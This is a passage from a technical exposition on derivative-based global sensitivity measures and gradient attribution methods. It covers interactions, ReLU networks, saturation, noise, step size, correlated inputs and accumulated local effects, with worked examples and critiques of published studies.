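Including the larger groups is useful. In $u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + 10u_1u_2u_3$, the piece $f_{12}$ is zero, and so is Friedman and Popescu's statistic for the pair, because averaging over $x_3$ removes the triple product. The cross-derivative is $10u_3$, which reveals that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. (Friedman and Popescu have separate statistics for three inputs, and for one input against all the rest, which also detect it.)

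The bound is good for finding pairs that don't interact. Roustant, in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for interactions*, gives an example with six inputs, uniform between −1 and 1:

$$f = \cos(-0.8 - 1.1x_1 + 1.1x_5 + x_3) + \sin(-0.5 + 0.9x_4 + x_2 - 1.1x_6)$$

Every input has a total index between 0.18 and 0.26, so ordinary screening removes none of them. But nine of the 15 pairs of inputs have a bound of zero. The other six pairs are all within two groups, $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$, and $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$. The model is therefore a sum of two functions, one for each group, which are much easier to approximate than one function of six inputs.

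Roustant warns against using the bounds to rank interactions, because the bounds have the same weakness as $\nu$ and the errors for the two inputs multiply. For an interaction that is linear in both inputs, the bound is 1.48 times the true value if both are uniform, and 16 times if both are exponential. In Sobol’ and Kucherenko's counterexample, $\nu_{12}$ is 27, which gives a bound of 79 per cent for an interaction that accounts for 5 per cent of the variance. The other five pairs correctly get zero.

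Computing the cross-derivatives of all pairs by finite differences takes $1 + d + d(d-1)/2$ runs per point. For 37 inputs this is 704 runs, compared with 38 for $\nu$. If the model supplies gradients, 38 gradients per point are enough, one at the point itself and one after a small step in each input. Screening with $\nu$ first also helps, because an interaction's share of the variance can't exceed the total index of either input. If five of the 37 inputs remain after screening, all their pairs take only 16 runs per point.

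### Networks with ReLU units

The cross-derivative doesn't work as it stands for many neural networks. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant inside each piece. Its second derivatives are therefore zero everywhere except at the boundaries between pieces, where they don't exist. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that earlier methods based on second derivatives therefore find no interactions in such networks.

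One ReLU unit is enough to show the problem. The larger of two inputs is

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The slope in $x_1$ is 1 where $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and 0 elsewhere, so it depends on $x_2$. For independent uniform inputs, the interaction accounts for 20 per cent of the variance, but the cross-derivative is zero at every sampled point. The bound of Roustant, Fruth and colleagues doesn't apply, because the slope jumps. *Function Trees* (2024) states that an interaction implies a non-zero cross-derivative for at least some input values, which is true of smooth functions but not of this one. The paper first defines interactions by differences, and that definition covers both kinds of function.

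The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve before differentiating. *Explaining Explanations* uses SoftPlus,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and relies on earlier work that found only small changes in the network's outputs and first-order attributions. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) also swaps the activations temporarily. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses a different smooth curve because it gave less noisy explanations. To avoid computing every pair of pixels, it starts from the most important pixel in a segment of the image and looks only for the pixels that interact with it, then repeats the search from the strongest of those.

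A smoothed network does have cross-derivatives, but their mean square depends heavily on $\beta$. In the example with the larger of two inputs, $\nu_{12}$ rises from about 1.5 at $\beta = 10$ to 16.5 at $\beta = 100$ and keeps growing, although the function hardly changes. The kink becomes a band whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$, while the cross-derivative inside it grows in proportion to $\beta$, so the mean square also grows in proportion to $\beta$. At $\beta = 100$, the upper bound on the interaction is about three times the entire output variance. The mean absolute cross-derivative changes much less, from 0.86 to 0.99, and seems the better choice for these networks.

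*SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the whole function instead of each unit, by averaging the network's output over random normal shifts $\delta$ of the input. Averaging the second derivatives at the shifted points would still give zero, but a result known as Stein's lemma makes it possible to use gradients alone:

$$\text{smoothed second derivatives} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla f(x+\delta)^T\right],$$

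where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each shift. If the slope in $x_1$ tends to be larger when the shift in $x_2$ is positive, the formula gives a positive cross-derivative. The result depends on $\sigma$, much as the other method depends on $\beta$. However, $\sigma$ is easier to choose, because it is the size of input change that the analyst wants to study.

Finite differences over larger steps avoid smoothing altogether. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) scores trained networks with the four-point contrast

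$$\Delta_{ij} = f(x) - f(x^{i}) - f(x^{j}) + f(x^{ij}),$$

where the superscripts mark the inputs that take a reference value instead of their own. The contrast is zero if $f$ is a sum of one function without $x_i$ and another without $x_j$. The interaction score is the average of its absolute value over many points and references.

If the inputs are independent and the reference values are fresh draws, a quarter of the mean squared contrast is exactly the combined variance of all the pieces that contain both inputs. Roustant's slides credit this formula to Liu and Owen. In the model $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, the contrast is $6(u_1-u_1')(u_2-u_2')$. Its mean square is 1, and a quarter of that is the interaction variance of 3/12. For a ReLU network with a few dozen inputs, the mean squared contrast seems the safest method, since it needs neither derivatives nor a choice of smoothing. With thousands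 of inputs there are too many pairs, and smoothed derivatives are more practical because one extra differentiation gives an input's interactions with all the others.

Any of these methods may find interactions that the network has learned from noise. Friedman and Popescu suggest a check that works for any fitted model. The analyst fits a second model that allows no interactions, creates artificial datasets by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions, and retrains the original type of model on each dataset. The retrained models' interaction scores show how large a score can be when the data contain no interaction. For a large network, this much retraining may be impractical.

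## What goes wrong when the model is flat, abrupt or noisy?

A derivative measures the response to a tiny change, so it is a poor guide to a model that responds mainly to large ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. This levelling-off is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no importance, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

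Averaging over many points helps only if some of them lie where the function rises. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 2, half the points have slope 1 and $\nu$ is 0.5. If all the data lie above 1, every slope is zero and so is $\nu$. Zero is the correct answer if the question is why outputs differ across the data, because the output is 1 everywhere. A variance-based measure would show no effect either. But explaining why the output is 1 and not 0 requires a comparison with a point outside the data, which neither measure includes.

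### Confident classifiers

Saturation is common in classifiers, because their last step squashes the network's raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into probabilities. The usual function for this is the softmax,

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

With two classes and a probability $p$ for the first, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (z_1 - z_2)}{\partial x}.$$

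The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a borderline example and about 0.001 for one the network classifies with 99.9 per cent confidence. When this factor is squared, one borderline example counts as much as about 63,000 confident ones with the same slopes in $z$. A $\nu$ computed from probabilities therefore mostly describes borderline examples, which makes it useful for finding inputs that could change a borderline decision but not for explaining the network's ordinary, confident predictions.

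The raw scores do not flatten out in this way, but the probabilities do not uniquely determine them. Lerma and Lucas (2023) explain in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same quantity to every $z$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the inputs. For example, the raw scores $(x_1,\ 0)$ and $(x_1 + 100x_2,\ 100x_2)$ give identical probabilities, but $\nu_2$ for the first class's score is 0 in the first version and 10,000 in the second. Two training runs could in principle produce these two versions.

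Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but accept that raw scores may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. They also suggest using $\log y_c$, although in their preliminary tests its results rarely differed noticeably from those of the probabilities. With two classes, the slope of $\log y_c$ still contains the factor $1-y_c$, which approaches zero as the network becomes confident of class $c$.

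For two classes, the difference $z_1 - z_2$ seems the best choice, because the arbitrary shift cancels and nothing squashes the result. With more classes, subtracting the average of all the scores from the target class's score has the same advantages. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated. It also shows that in Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight regions of an image, the map computed from a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's raw-score map and those of the other classes. The subtraction removes regions that are really evidence for another class. But each weight is the product of two classes' probabilities, so the map still fades as the classifier becomes confident.

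### Steep steps

In a steep model almost all of the change happens in a narrow zone. Take

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-1/2)}}$$

with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, where a larger $k$ makes the step from 0 to 1 sharper. Since $f' = kf(1-f)$, the mean squared derivative is

$$\nu = \int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx = k\int f(1-f)\,df \approx \frac{k}{6}.$$

In the same way, the average of $f(1-f)$ is about $1/k$, which gives a variance of about $1/4 - 1/k$.

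| $k$ | Variance | Mean absolute derivative | $\nu$ | Upper bound on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.67 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.249 | 1.00 | 167 | 68 |

The true index is 1 in every row, because there is only one input. Raising $k$ from 100 to 1,000 changes the output only near the middle but multiplies $\nu$ by ten. If the model had a second input with a smooth effect, the first input's rank by $\nu$ would depend on how sharp the step was. The mean absolute derivative is much more stable here.

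The large true value is also hard to estimate. At $k = 100$, the slope is above a tenth of its peak on only 7.3 per cent of the range, and a sample of 20 random points misses this zone entirely about 22 per cent of the time. In those cases, the estimate of $\nu$ averages about 0.07 instead of 16.7. A standard error of 10 per cent requires about 2,500 points. The redraw formula, which compares outputs at points far apart, needs only about 100 pairs of runs for the same relative accuracy.

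### Gaps in the data

Now suppose the data form two clusters, one between 0 and 0.3 and the other between 0.7 and 1, with half the points in each. At $k = 100$ the output is almost exactly 0 in the first cluster and 1 in the second. The input determines the output completely, and its variance is 1/4. But no data point lies on the step, so $\nu$ falls to about $10^{-15}$, and more points from the same clusters would not help.

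The variance bound still holds, but it is infinite here because a distribution with a gap has no finite Poincaré constant. An analyst who rescales the input to the interval from 0 to 1 and uses the constant for uniform inputs, $1/\pi^2$, might discard the only input that matters.

Even a nearly empty gap is a problem. If 1 per cent of the data were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the constant would be finite but at least 39 times that of a uniform input. A histogram of each input is therefore worth a look before screening. (Any finite dataset has small gaps between its points, so the bound only makes sense for the distribution behind the data.)

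Inputs coded as 0 or 1 are the extreme case, because the training data contain no values in between to determine a network's slope at either point. For such an input, the difference $f(1,z) - f(0,z)$, where $z$ is the other inputs, is a better measure than the slope.

### Trees and other models that jump

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts a constant in each. Its derivative is zero inside every box and does not exist at the edges, so $\nu$ is zero for every input, however accurate the tree is. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which add up many trees.

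Finite differences do give positive scores, but the scores depend on the step. For a jump of size $J$ at a place where the input has density $\rho$, a step of length $h$ crosses the jump with probability $\rho h$, and the squared slope is then $J^2/h^2$. The average is

$$\frac{J^2\rho}{h},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. A jump from 0 to 1 in a uniform input scores 100 with $h = 0.01$ and 1,000 with $h = 0.001$.

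Yue and Ökten tested a function of this kind. Its ten inputs are standard normal, and the output is 1 if a weighted sum of them is positive and 0 otherwise. They estimated $\nu$ from 10,000 points with $h = 0.001$. With typical weights, only about ten of the 100,000 steps can be expected to cross the jump, and each crossing adds exactly 100 to an input's score. The reported scores look like such a count, since four inputs came out about equal. By total Sobol' index, one of those four was the second most important input and another only the sixth. (The weights printed in the paper would make the second input the most important, while the text names the ninth, so they probably come from different runs.)

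### Noise

Many simulators give slightly different outputs for the same inputs, because they use random numbers. Others are deterministic but have small irregular errors, for example from an iterative solver that stops as soon as its answer is close enough. Suppose each run has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A finite difference subtracts two runs and divides by $h$, so the estimate of $\nu_i$ is on average

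$$\nu_i + \frac{2\sigma^2}{h^2}$$

for a smooth model and a small step. More points make this estimate more precise but do not remove the second term.

Yue and Ökten show how large that term can be with the function

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,z_i + 10\,(z_1z_2 - z_9z_{10}) + \text{noise},$$

whose inputs are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. They again used 10,000 points and a step of 0.001. The table gives the exact expected scores.

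| Input | True $\nu$ | Noise of size 0.01 | Noise of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 9.3 | 209.3 | 2,000,009 |
| $z_3$ | 9 | 209 | 2,000,009 |
| $z_5$ | 25 | 225 | 2,000,025 |
| $z_{10}$ | 108.3 | 308.3 | 2,000,108 |

The smaller noise is less than 0.2 per cent of the output's standard deviation and would be invisible in most plots. It still adds $2\cdot0.01^2/0.001^2 = 200$ to every score, more than the largest true value. The order mostly survives because the sampling error is only about 3 or 4, but $z_{10}$ now looks 1.5 times as important as $z_1$ instead of 12 times. With the larger noise, the sampling error is about 28,000, which is too large to distinguish the inputs. Consistent with this, Yue and Ökten found that at the lower noise level $\nu$ still ranked most inputs correctly but distorted their relative sizes, and at the higher level all the inputs appeared equally important.

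If the noise comes from a random-number generator, using the same seed for both runs reduces the noise in their difference, and removes it entirely when the noise is simply added to the output, as it is here. If the analyst can't set the seed, they can estimate $\sigma$ from repeated runs at one point and subtract $2\sigma^2/h^2$ from each score. This works for the smaller noise but not for the larger one, because the sampling error remains. Another option is to differentiate a smooth surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* argues that a well-built surrogate controls the noise enough for explanation scores to be stable, but those scores can still be wrong if the surrogate has smoothed away a real step.

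Noise also produces a recognisable pattern in the gradient matrix. All the differences at one point share the same starting run, so an error in that run affects every slope. With pure noise, the eigenvalue for the direction in which all inputs move equally is therefore $d+1$ times as large as each of the other $d-1$ eigenvalues. With ten inputs, it should make up 55 per cent of the total and each of the others 5 per cent.

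These are almost exactly the figures in an example from *The Global Active Subspace Method* (2023), an earlier paper by Yue and Ökten. The model prices a financial option with ten inputs, and each run simulates ten random paths for the volatility of the underlying asset. The first eigenvalue accounted for 55.6 per cent of the total, and the others for between 4.5 and 5.6 per cent each. Yue and Ökten chose one direction because of the large gap after the first eigenvalue. That direction probably describes the noise and little of the option's behaviour.

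### Varying the step

The simplest remedy for noise is a larger step. Increasing $h$ from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the noise term 10,000 times smaller. *The Global Active Subspace Method* compared steps of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 on a noisy quadratic function, and the largest gave the best results. Larger steps also reach across flat regions and narrow jumps. On a four-level grid, for example, every elementary effect of the steep sigmoid is 1.5 because every step crosses the jump.

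Sundararajan and colleagues agree that large steps avoid the problem of flat regions, but they object to methods that take large steps separately at each layer of a network. The chain rule does not hold for large steps, so these methods can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function. The objection does not apply to Morris's method because it changes an input and compares the outputs of the whole model.

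But a large step misses effects much narrower than itself. Variogram methods avoid committing to one step by computing the mean squared change for many of them:

$$M_i(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_i+h,\dots,x_d) - f(x)\big)^2\right]$$

The variogram, a tool from geostatistics, is a plot of half of $M_i(h)$ against $h$. If the model is smooth and $h$ is small, the output changes by about $h$ times the slope, so $M_i(h) \approx h^2\nu_i$. If the model has a jump, $M_i(h)$ grows in proportion to $h$. If it has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $M_i(h)$ starts at $2\sigma^2$ instead of zero. Plotting $M_i(h)$ for a few small steps can therefore show whether a large $\nu_i$ comes from a smooth effect, a jump or noise.

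At the other end of the scale is the redraw formula. If $x_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the analyst replaces it with a fresh value, the distance it moves is random, and short moves are more likely than long ones. The density of a move of length $h$ is $2(1-h)$. The total variance due to $x_i$ is half the mean squared change, so

$$D_i^{\text{tot}} = \int_0^1 (1-h)\,M_i(h)\,dh,$$

where $M_i(h)$ averages over the starting points from which a step of $h$ stays inside the range. For a straight line with slope 1, $M_i(h) = h^2$ and the integral is 1/12, as it should be. So $\nu$ and the total index come from the same curve. One depends only on its beginning and the other on all of it, with most of the weight usually on longer steps.

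Dividing $M(h)$ by $h^2$ gives the mean squared slope over steps of length $h$. The table compares a straight line, the steep sigmoid with $k = 100$ and the ripple $0.1\sin(40\pi x)$ from the first section.

| Step $h$ | Straight line | Steep sigmoid | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 16.7 | 79 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 16.6 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Variance, by redrawing | 0.083 | 0.24 | 0.005 |

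The ripple scores exactly zero at 0.1 and 0.5 because those steps cover a whole number of waves, which is a good reason not to rely on a single large step. If the analyst cares about changes of a known size, such as a sensor's error, it makes sense to set $h$ to that size. Otherwise, it is worth computing the whole curve, although each extra step length takes another model run per input at every point.

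### Global activity scores

Yue and Ökten's global activity scores, which replace each derivative with the slope between an input's current value and a fresh one, also average over steps of many lengths. With all the directions kept, the score of a uniform input on the unit interval is

$$\gamma_i = \int_0^1 2(1-h)\,\frac{M_i(h)}{h^2}\,dh.$$

For a quadratic function of standard normal inputs, Yue and Ökten proved that $\gamma_i$ equals the total variance due to $x_i$. For $f = x^2$, both are 2, while $\nu$ is 4. For uniform inputs on the unit interval, they proved that $S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \gamma_i/(2D)$. For a linear effect, this bound is six times the true value, whereas the bound from $\nu$ is 22 per cent too high.

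In the noise test, the global scores did much better than $\nu$. The smaller noise hardly affected them, and with the larger noise they still followed the pattern of the total indices when all ten directions were kept. This is surprising given the formula above. With independent noise, $M_i(h)$ does not fall to zero as $h$ does, so the integral of $M_i(h)/h^2$ is infinite. The integral is also infinite for a jump, though it diverges more slowly. In theory, then, the score has no finite value for models with noise or jumps, where it seems most useful.

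The way the algorithm picks new values probably explains this. It shifts the current value along the range by a point of a Sobol' sequence, wrapping around at the end, rather than drawing a new value at random, partly to avoid very short moves. Yue and Ökten describe a run of this test with one new value per point, and their earlier paper gives 0.5 as the sequence's first number. If both details apply here, every input moved by exactly half its range. The noise then adds only $2\sigma^2/0.5^2 = 8\sigma^2$ to each score, which is 0.0008 for the smaller noise and 8 for the larger.

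On this reading, the improvement comes from the long step, and the eigenvectors contribute little. Elementary effects with a step of 2/3 would do slightly better, since noise adds only $4.5\sigma^2$ to their mean square. With the redraw formula, noise adds $\sigma^2$ to every input's total variance. At the larger noise level, this more than doubles the smallest values but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

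Yue and Ökten also report that, at the higher noise level, the global scores ranked all ten inputs correctly from ten points, while the total indices needed 1,000. The ten-point result looks like luck, because the true scores of $z_1$ and $z_3$ are 9.3 and 9, and the sampling error of the score for $z_3$ with ten points is about 6.

### A power system and its units

Yue and Ökten's most realistic test is a standard model of an electricity grid with 14 nodes. The inputs are the active power at each node, and the output is the voltage at node 9. Each input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half its mean, so the standard deviations range from 0 to 47. With the scores scaled to sum to 1, nodes 4, 6 and 14 had $\nu$ values of at most 0.00003, although their total Sobol' indices were 0.22, 0.09 and 0.08. The global scores were close to the total indices.

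The paper attributes this to the inputs' large variance, but a more basic problem may be that the inputs were not on a common scale. Yue and Ökten don't mention rescaling them for $\nu$, while the algorithm for the global scores is written for standard normal inputs. If they computed $\nu$ in the original units, comparing it with shares of the output variance was unfair.

However, units cannot explain the whole result. In the original units, a narrow input gets a higher $\nu$ than a wide one with the same effect on the output variance. Node 9 had the highest $\nu$ and an input standard deviation of 14.75, against 5.6 for node 6. The missing rescaling should therefore have favored node 6 over node 9 by a factor of nearly seven. It should also have favored node 14, but nodes 6 and 14 both scored almost zero.

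The solver is a more likely cause. It finds the voltages by Newton's method, which repeats a calculation until the remaining error is small enough. A step of 0.001 may change the voltage by less than this error, and the differences would then mostly reflect where the solver stopped. Repeating the test with steps of 0.1 and 1 would be an easy way to check this. Without that check, the test is stronger evidence against very small steps than against $\nu$.

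### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients, the path-averaging method from Katakam's image test, to deal with saturation. It explains one prediction relative to a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

For $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the values for all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. This property is called completeness.

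Completeness provides a check that $\nu$ lacks. On the steep sigmoid with $k = 100$, 20 evenly spaced midpoints between 0 and 1 give a total of about 0.71 instead of 1, which shows that the path needs more points. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, explaining a prediction usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The path can also run through long flat stretches. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much the gradients there influence the result, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also treats saturation along the path as a problem to solve.

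Averaging the absolute values of integrated gradients over a dataset gives a global score, but that score doesn't measure sensitivity. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. The system's states form two lobes, and near the centre between them a small disturbance can change which lobe comes next. The network's slopes were correctly largest there. Integrated gradients, with the average state as the baseline, gave all three inputs little importance there, probably because a state near the baseline leaves little change to explain. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of method suit different questions. A forecaster worried about errors in today's measurements would need the slopes.

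They also warn that an average state used as the baseline may never occur in reality. Even a path between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones that the network wasn't trained on.

Expected gradients replace the single baseline with many, drawn from the dataset, and average the results. This fixes the two-cluster example. For a point in the upper cluster, half the baselines are in the same cluster and give 0, and half are in the lower cluster and give 1, so the point's value is 1/2. For a point in the lower cluster, it is −1/2. The mean square is 1/4, which equals the full output variance, whereas $\nu$ was almost zero. Completeness guarantees this result for a single input, whatever the network does inside the gap. With several inputs, it guarantees only the total, and how that total is divided among them depends on the network's behaviour along paths that may cross empty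 regions.

### Smoothing the slopes

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, which amounts to differentiating a smoothed version of the model. This works well against fine wiggles. For example, smoothing the ripple with normally distributed shifts of standard deviation 0.02 reduces its $\nu$ from 79 to about 0.14.

Smoothing is much less effective against saturation, because the shifts must be large enough to reach the part of the model that still responds. At $x = 2$ in the ReLU example, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 reach the slope in only 2.3 per cent of copies, so the smoothed slope is 0.023. In the two-cluster example, shifts of 0.1 raise $\nu$ to only about 0.02. Multiplying this by the input's variance gives an estimated contribution to the output variance of about 0.003, while the true contribution is 0.25. Larger shifts would reach the step more often,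 but they would also blur real detail in the model and, with many inputs, move the copies far from realistic data.

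## Can the scores be trusted when the inputs are correlated?

Correlation leaves parts of the input space without data. A housing dataset may contain many large houses and many one-bedroom homes but hardly any large house with one bedroom. This causes two problems for $\nu$. The slopes no longer limit an input's share of the variance, and the data may not determine the slopes.

### The link with variance

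Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are standard normal and their correlation is $\rho$. Both slopes are 1 everywhere, so each input has $\nu = 1$ whatever $\rho$ is. The output variance is $2 + 2\rho$, which falls to 0.2 at $\rho = -0.9$ because the inputs then mostly cancel.

| | $\rho=-0.9$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance $D$ | 0.2 | 2 | 3.8 |
| $\nu_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
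| Usual upper bound, $\nu_1/D$ | 5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Share of variance removed by learning $x_1$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Share left after learning $x_2$ | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last two rows are the first-order and total Sobol' indices of $x_1$. With independent inputs, the bound would hold for both. At $\rho = 0.9$ the bound is 0.26, yet learning $x_1$ removes 95 per cent of the variance, because it also reveals most of $x_2$. The first-order index is also larger than the total index, which is impossible with independent inputs. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that the ordinary indices are easy to misread when inputs are dependent, since an input's index includes effects of its dependence on other inputs.

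The total index stays below the bound in this table, but this isn't guaranteed in general. With dependent inputs, $x_1$ may cover its whole range overall but have a gap in the middle when $x_2$ is large. If the output rises only inside that gap, the rise adds to the variance but not to $\nu$, as in the earlier example with two clusters. *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* (Lamboni, 2026) also states that the derivative-based upper bounds fail for dependent inputs.

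Screening can go badly wrong as a result. Take

$$f = x_0 + 0.1\,(x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{10}),$$

where every input is standard normal, $x_0$ is independent of the rest, and the other ten all have correlations of 0.9 with one another. The usual bound is 0.5 per cent for each of the ten, and the bounds sum to about 5 per cent. But the ten inputs move together, and as a group they account for 48 per cent of the variance. An analyst who fixed them all would lose almost half of the output's variation.

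### Slopes that the data do not determine

Now suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, such as the same temperature recorded twice. Three models then agree on every data point:

| Model | $\nu_1$ | $\nu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2x_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | 9 | 1 |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ fit equally well however much data there is, so the scores depend on the training method. For example, a penalty on the squares of the coefficients favours $x_1 + x_2$, while a penalty on their absolute values is the same for both models.

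Inputs that are nearly copies of each other cause a milder version of the problem. Let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear regression on 100 observations then estimates each slope with a standard error of about 1, ten times as large as with uncorrelated inputs. This barely affects the predictions, because the errors in the two slopes nearly cancel wherever there are data. But the errors don't cancel when each slope is squared to estimate its $\nu$, so the average estimate is about 2 instead of 1.

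When both inputs move together, the output changes twice as fast as each input in all three models. The diagonal entries of the gradient matrix $C$ differ between the models, but the mean squared slope $w^TCw$ for $w = (1,1)$ is 4 in every one. It is therefore safer to treat strongly correlated inputs as one group and report the slope in the direction in which they vary together.

### A fault or a correct answer?

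A partial derivative changes one input while holding the others fixed. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, even the smallest step makes the two differ, which never happens in the data, so $\nu$ depends on how the model behaves in a direction for which there were no training examples. Because the step is tiny, $\nu$ does not depend on the model's predictions far from the data, whereas permutation importance does.

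If the question is about the function, $x_2$ should score zero in the model $2x_1$, because the model ignores it. An engineer who can set the two inputs separately needs to know that. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) argue that, for fitted models, an input absent from the formula should score zero, and that a standardised input with coefficient $\beta_j$ in a linear model should score $\beta_j^2$, whatever its correlations. If two inputs have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation, scores that had to add up to the output variance would be close to zero, suggesting that neither input matters. This would mislead anyone who might later control them separately.

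The total Sobol' index does not meet this standard. In the model $x_1 + x_2 + 0.3x_3$, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99 and $x_3$ is independent of both. The variance left once all the other inputs are known is 0.02 for $x_1$ and 0.09 for $x_3$, so the input with the smallest coefficient ranks highest. The mean squared derivative, $\nu_j$, is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.09 for $x_3$. Zhu and Apley set derivative-based indices aside as problematic for fitted models, but for a linear model with standardised inputs, $\nu_j$ equals the $\beta_j^2$ they ask for.

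An input can have little effect in the model and still help predict the outcome if it is correlated with another input. Zhu and Apley recall that citrus prevents scurvy through its vitamin C, which boiling degrades. A good model with both citrus and vitamin C as inputs would have a slope near zero in citrus. That slope is right for a ship's cook who plans to boil the juice, but someone predicting which sailors will fall ill could learn a lot from how much fresh citrus they eat.

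The case for direct effects also assumes that the data determine the model's slopes. This fails when inputs are exact copies of each other. $\nu$ still correctly describes the trained model, but the slopes depend partly on arbitrary choices made in training. Retraining the model from several random starts and comparing the scores can reveal this, but similar scores don't rule it out, because the same training method may make the same arbitrary choice every time.

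### Rewriting dependent inputs

Some inputs cannot move alone even in principle. If the fractions of three ingredients must add up to one, raising one fraction has to lower another. Lamboni and Kucherenko (2021), in *Multivariate sensitivity analysis and derivative-based global sensitivity measures with dependent variables*, let the other inputs respond. For each input $x_j$, they write the remaining inputs as a function of $x_j$ and some new variables $Z$ that are independent of it:

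$$x_{\sim j} = r(x_j, Z).$$

Substituting this into $f$ gives a function $g(x_j, Z)$ with independent inputs. Its slope in $x_j$ follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k\ne j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial r_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

The sum adds the changes in the output that come from the other inputs moving along with $x_j$. For two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the function $r$ is

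$$x_2 = \rho x_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z.$$

In the model $x_1 + x_2$, the new slope is $1 + \rho$. Its square divided by the output variance is $(1+\rho)/2$, which is the share of variance that learning $x_1$ removes. The variance bound applies again because $x_1$ and $Z$ are independent, but it now limits the total index of $x_1$ in $g$ rather than $f$.

This also removes the ambiguity for exact copies. In that case, $r$ is $x_2 = x_1$, so the new slope is 2 in all three models and both inputs score 4. The drawback is that $x_2$ scores 4 even in the model $2x_1$, which does not use it. The scores also overlap, so adding them makes no sense. At $\rho = 0.9$, for example, each of the two inputs gets 95 per cent of the variance.

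The construction requires the joint distribution of the inputs, which an analyst with a modest dataset knows only roughly. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (2021) derives functions like $r$ either from data or from a copula, which describes how the inputs depend on one another, separately from their individual distributions. Lamboni's *Derivative Formulas and Gradient of Functions with Non-Independent Variables* extends the idea to whole gradients and argues that the derivative with respect to one input should include the accompanying changes in the others.

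*Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables* (2026) uses such gradients to find influential directions. Its simulations compared derivative-based active subspaces with those built from other sensitivity measures, and no approach was consistently best across functions.

Using a Shapley value doesn't solve the problem by itself. Duan and Ökten apply their derivative-based version to stock prices and Boston house prices, where the inputs are dependent. But their formula uses ordinary slopes, so it gives the three equivalent models different scores of (1.5, 1.5), (4, 0) and (10.5, 2.5).

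### Accumulated local effects

Another approach keeps the ordinary derivative but is careful about where to average it. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), which produce a curve for each input. At each value of $x_1$, the method averages the slope only over points with a similar $x_1$, and then adds up these averages along the range:

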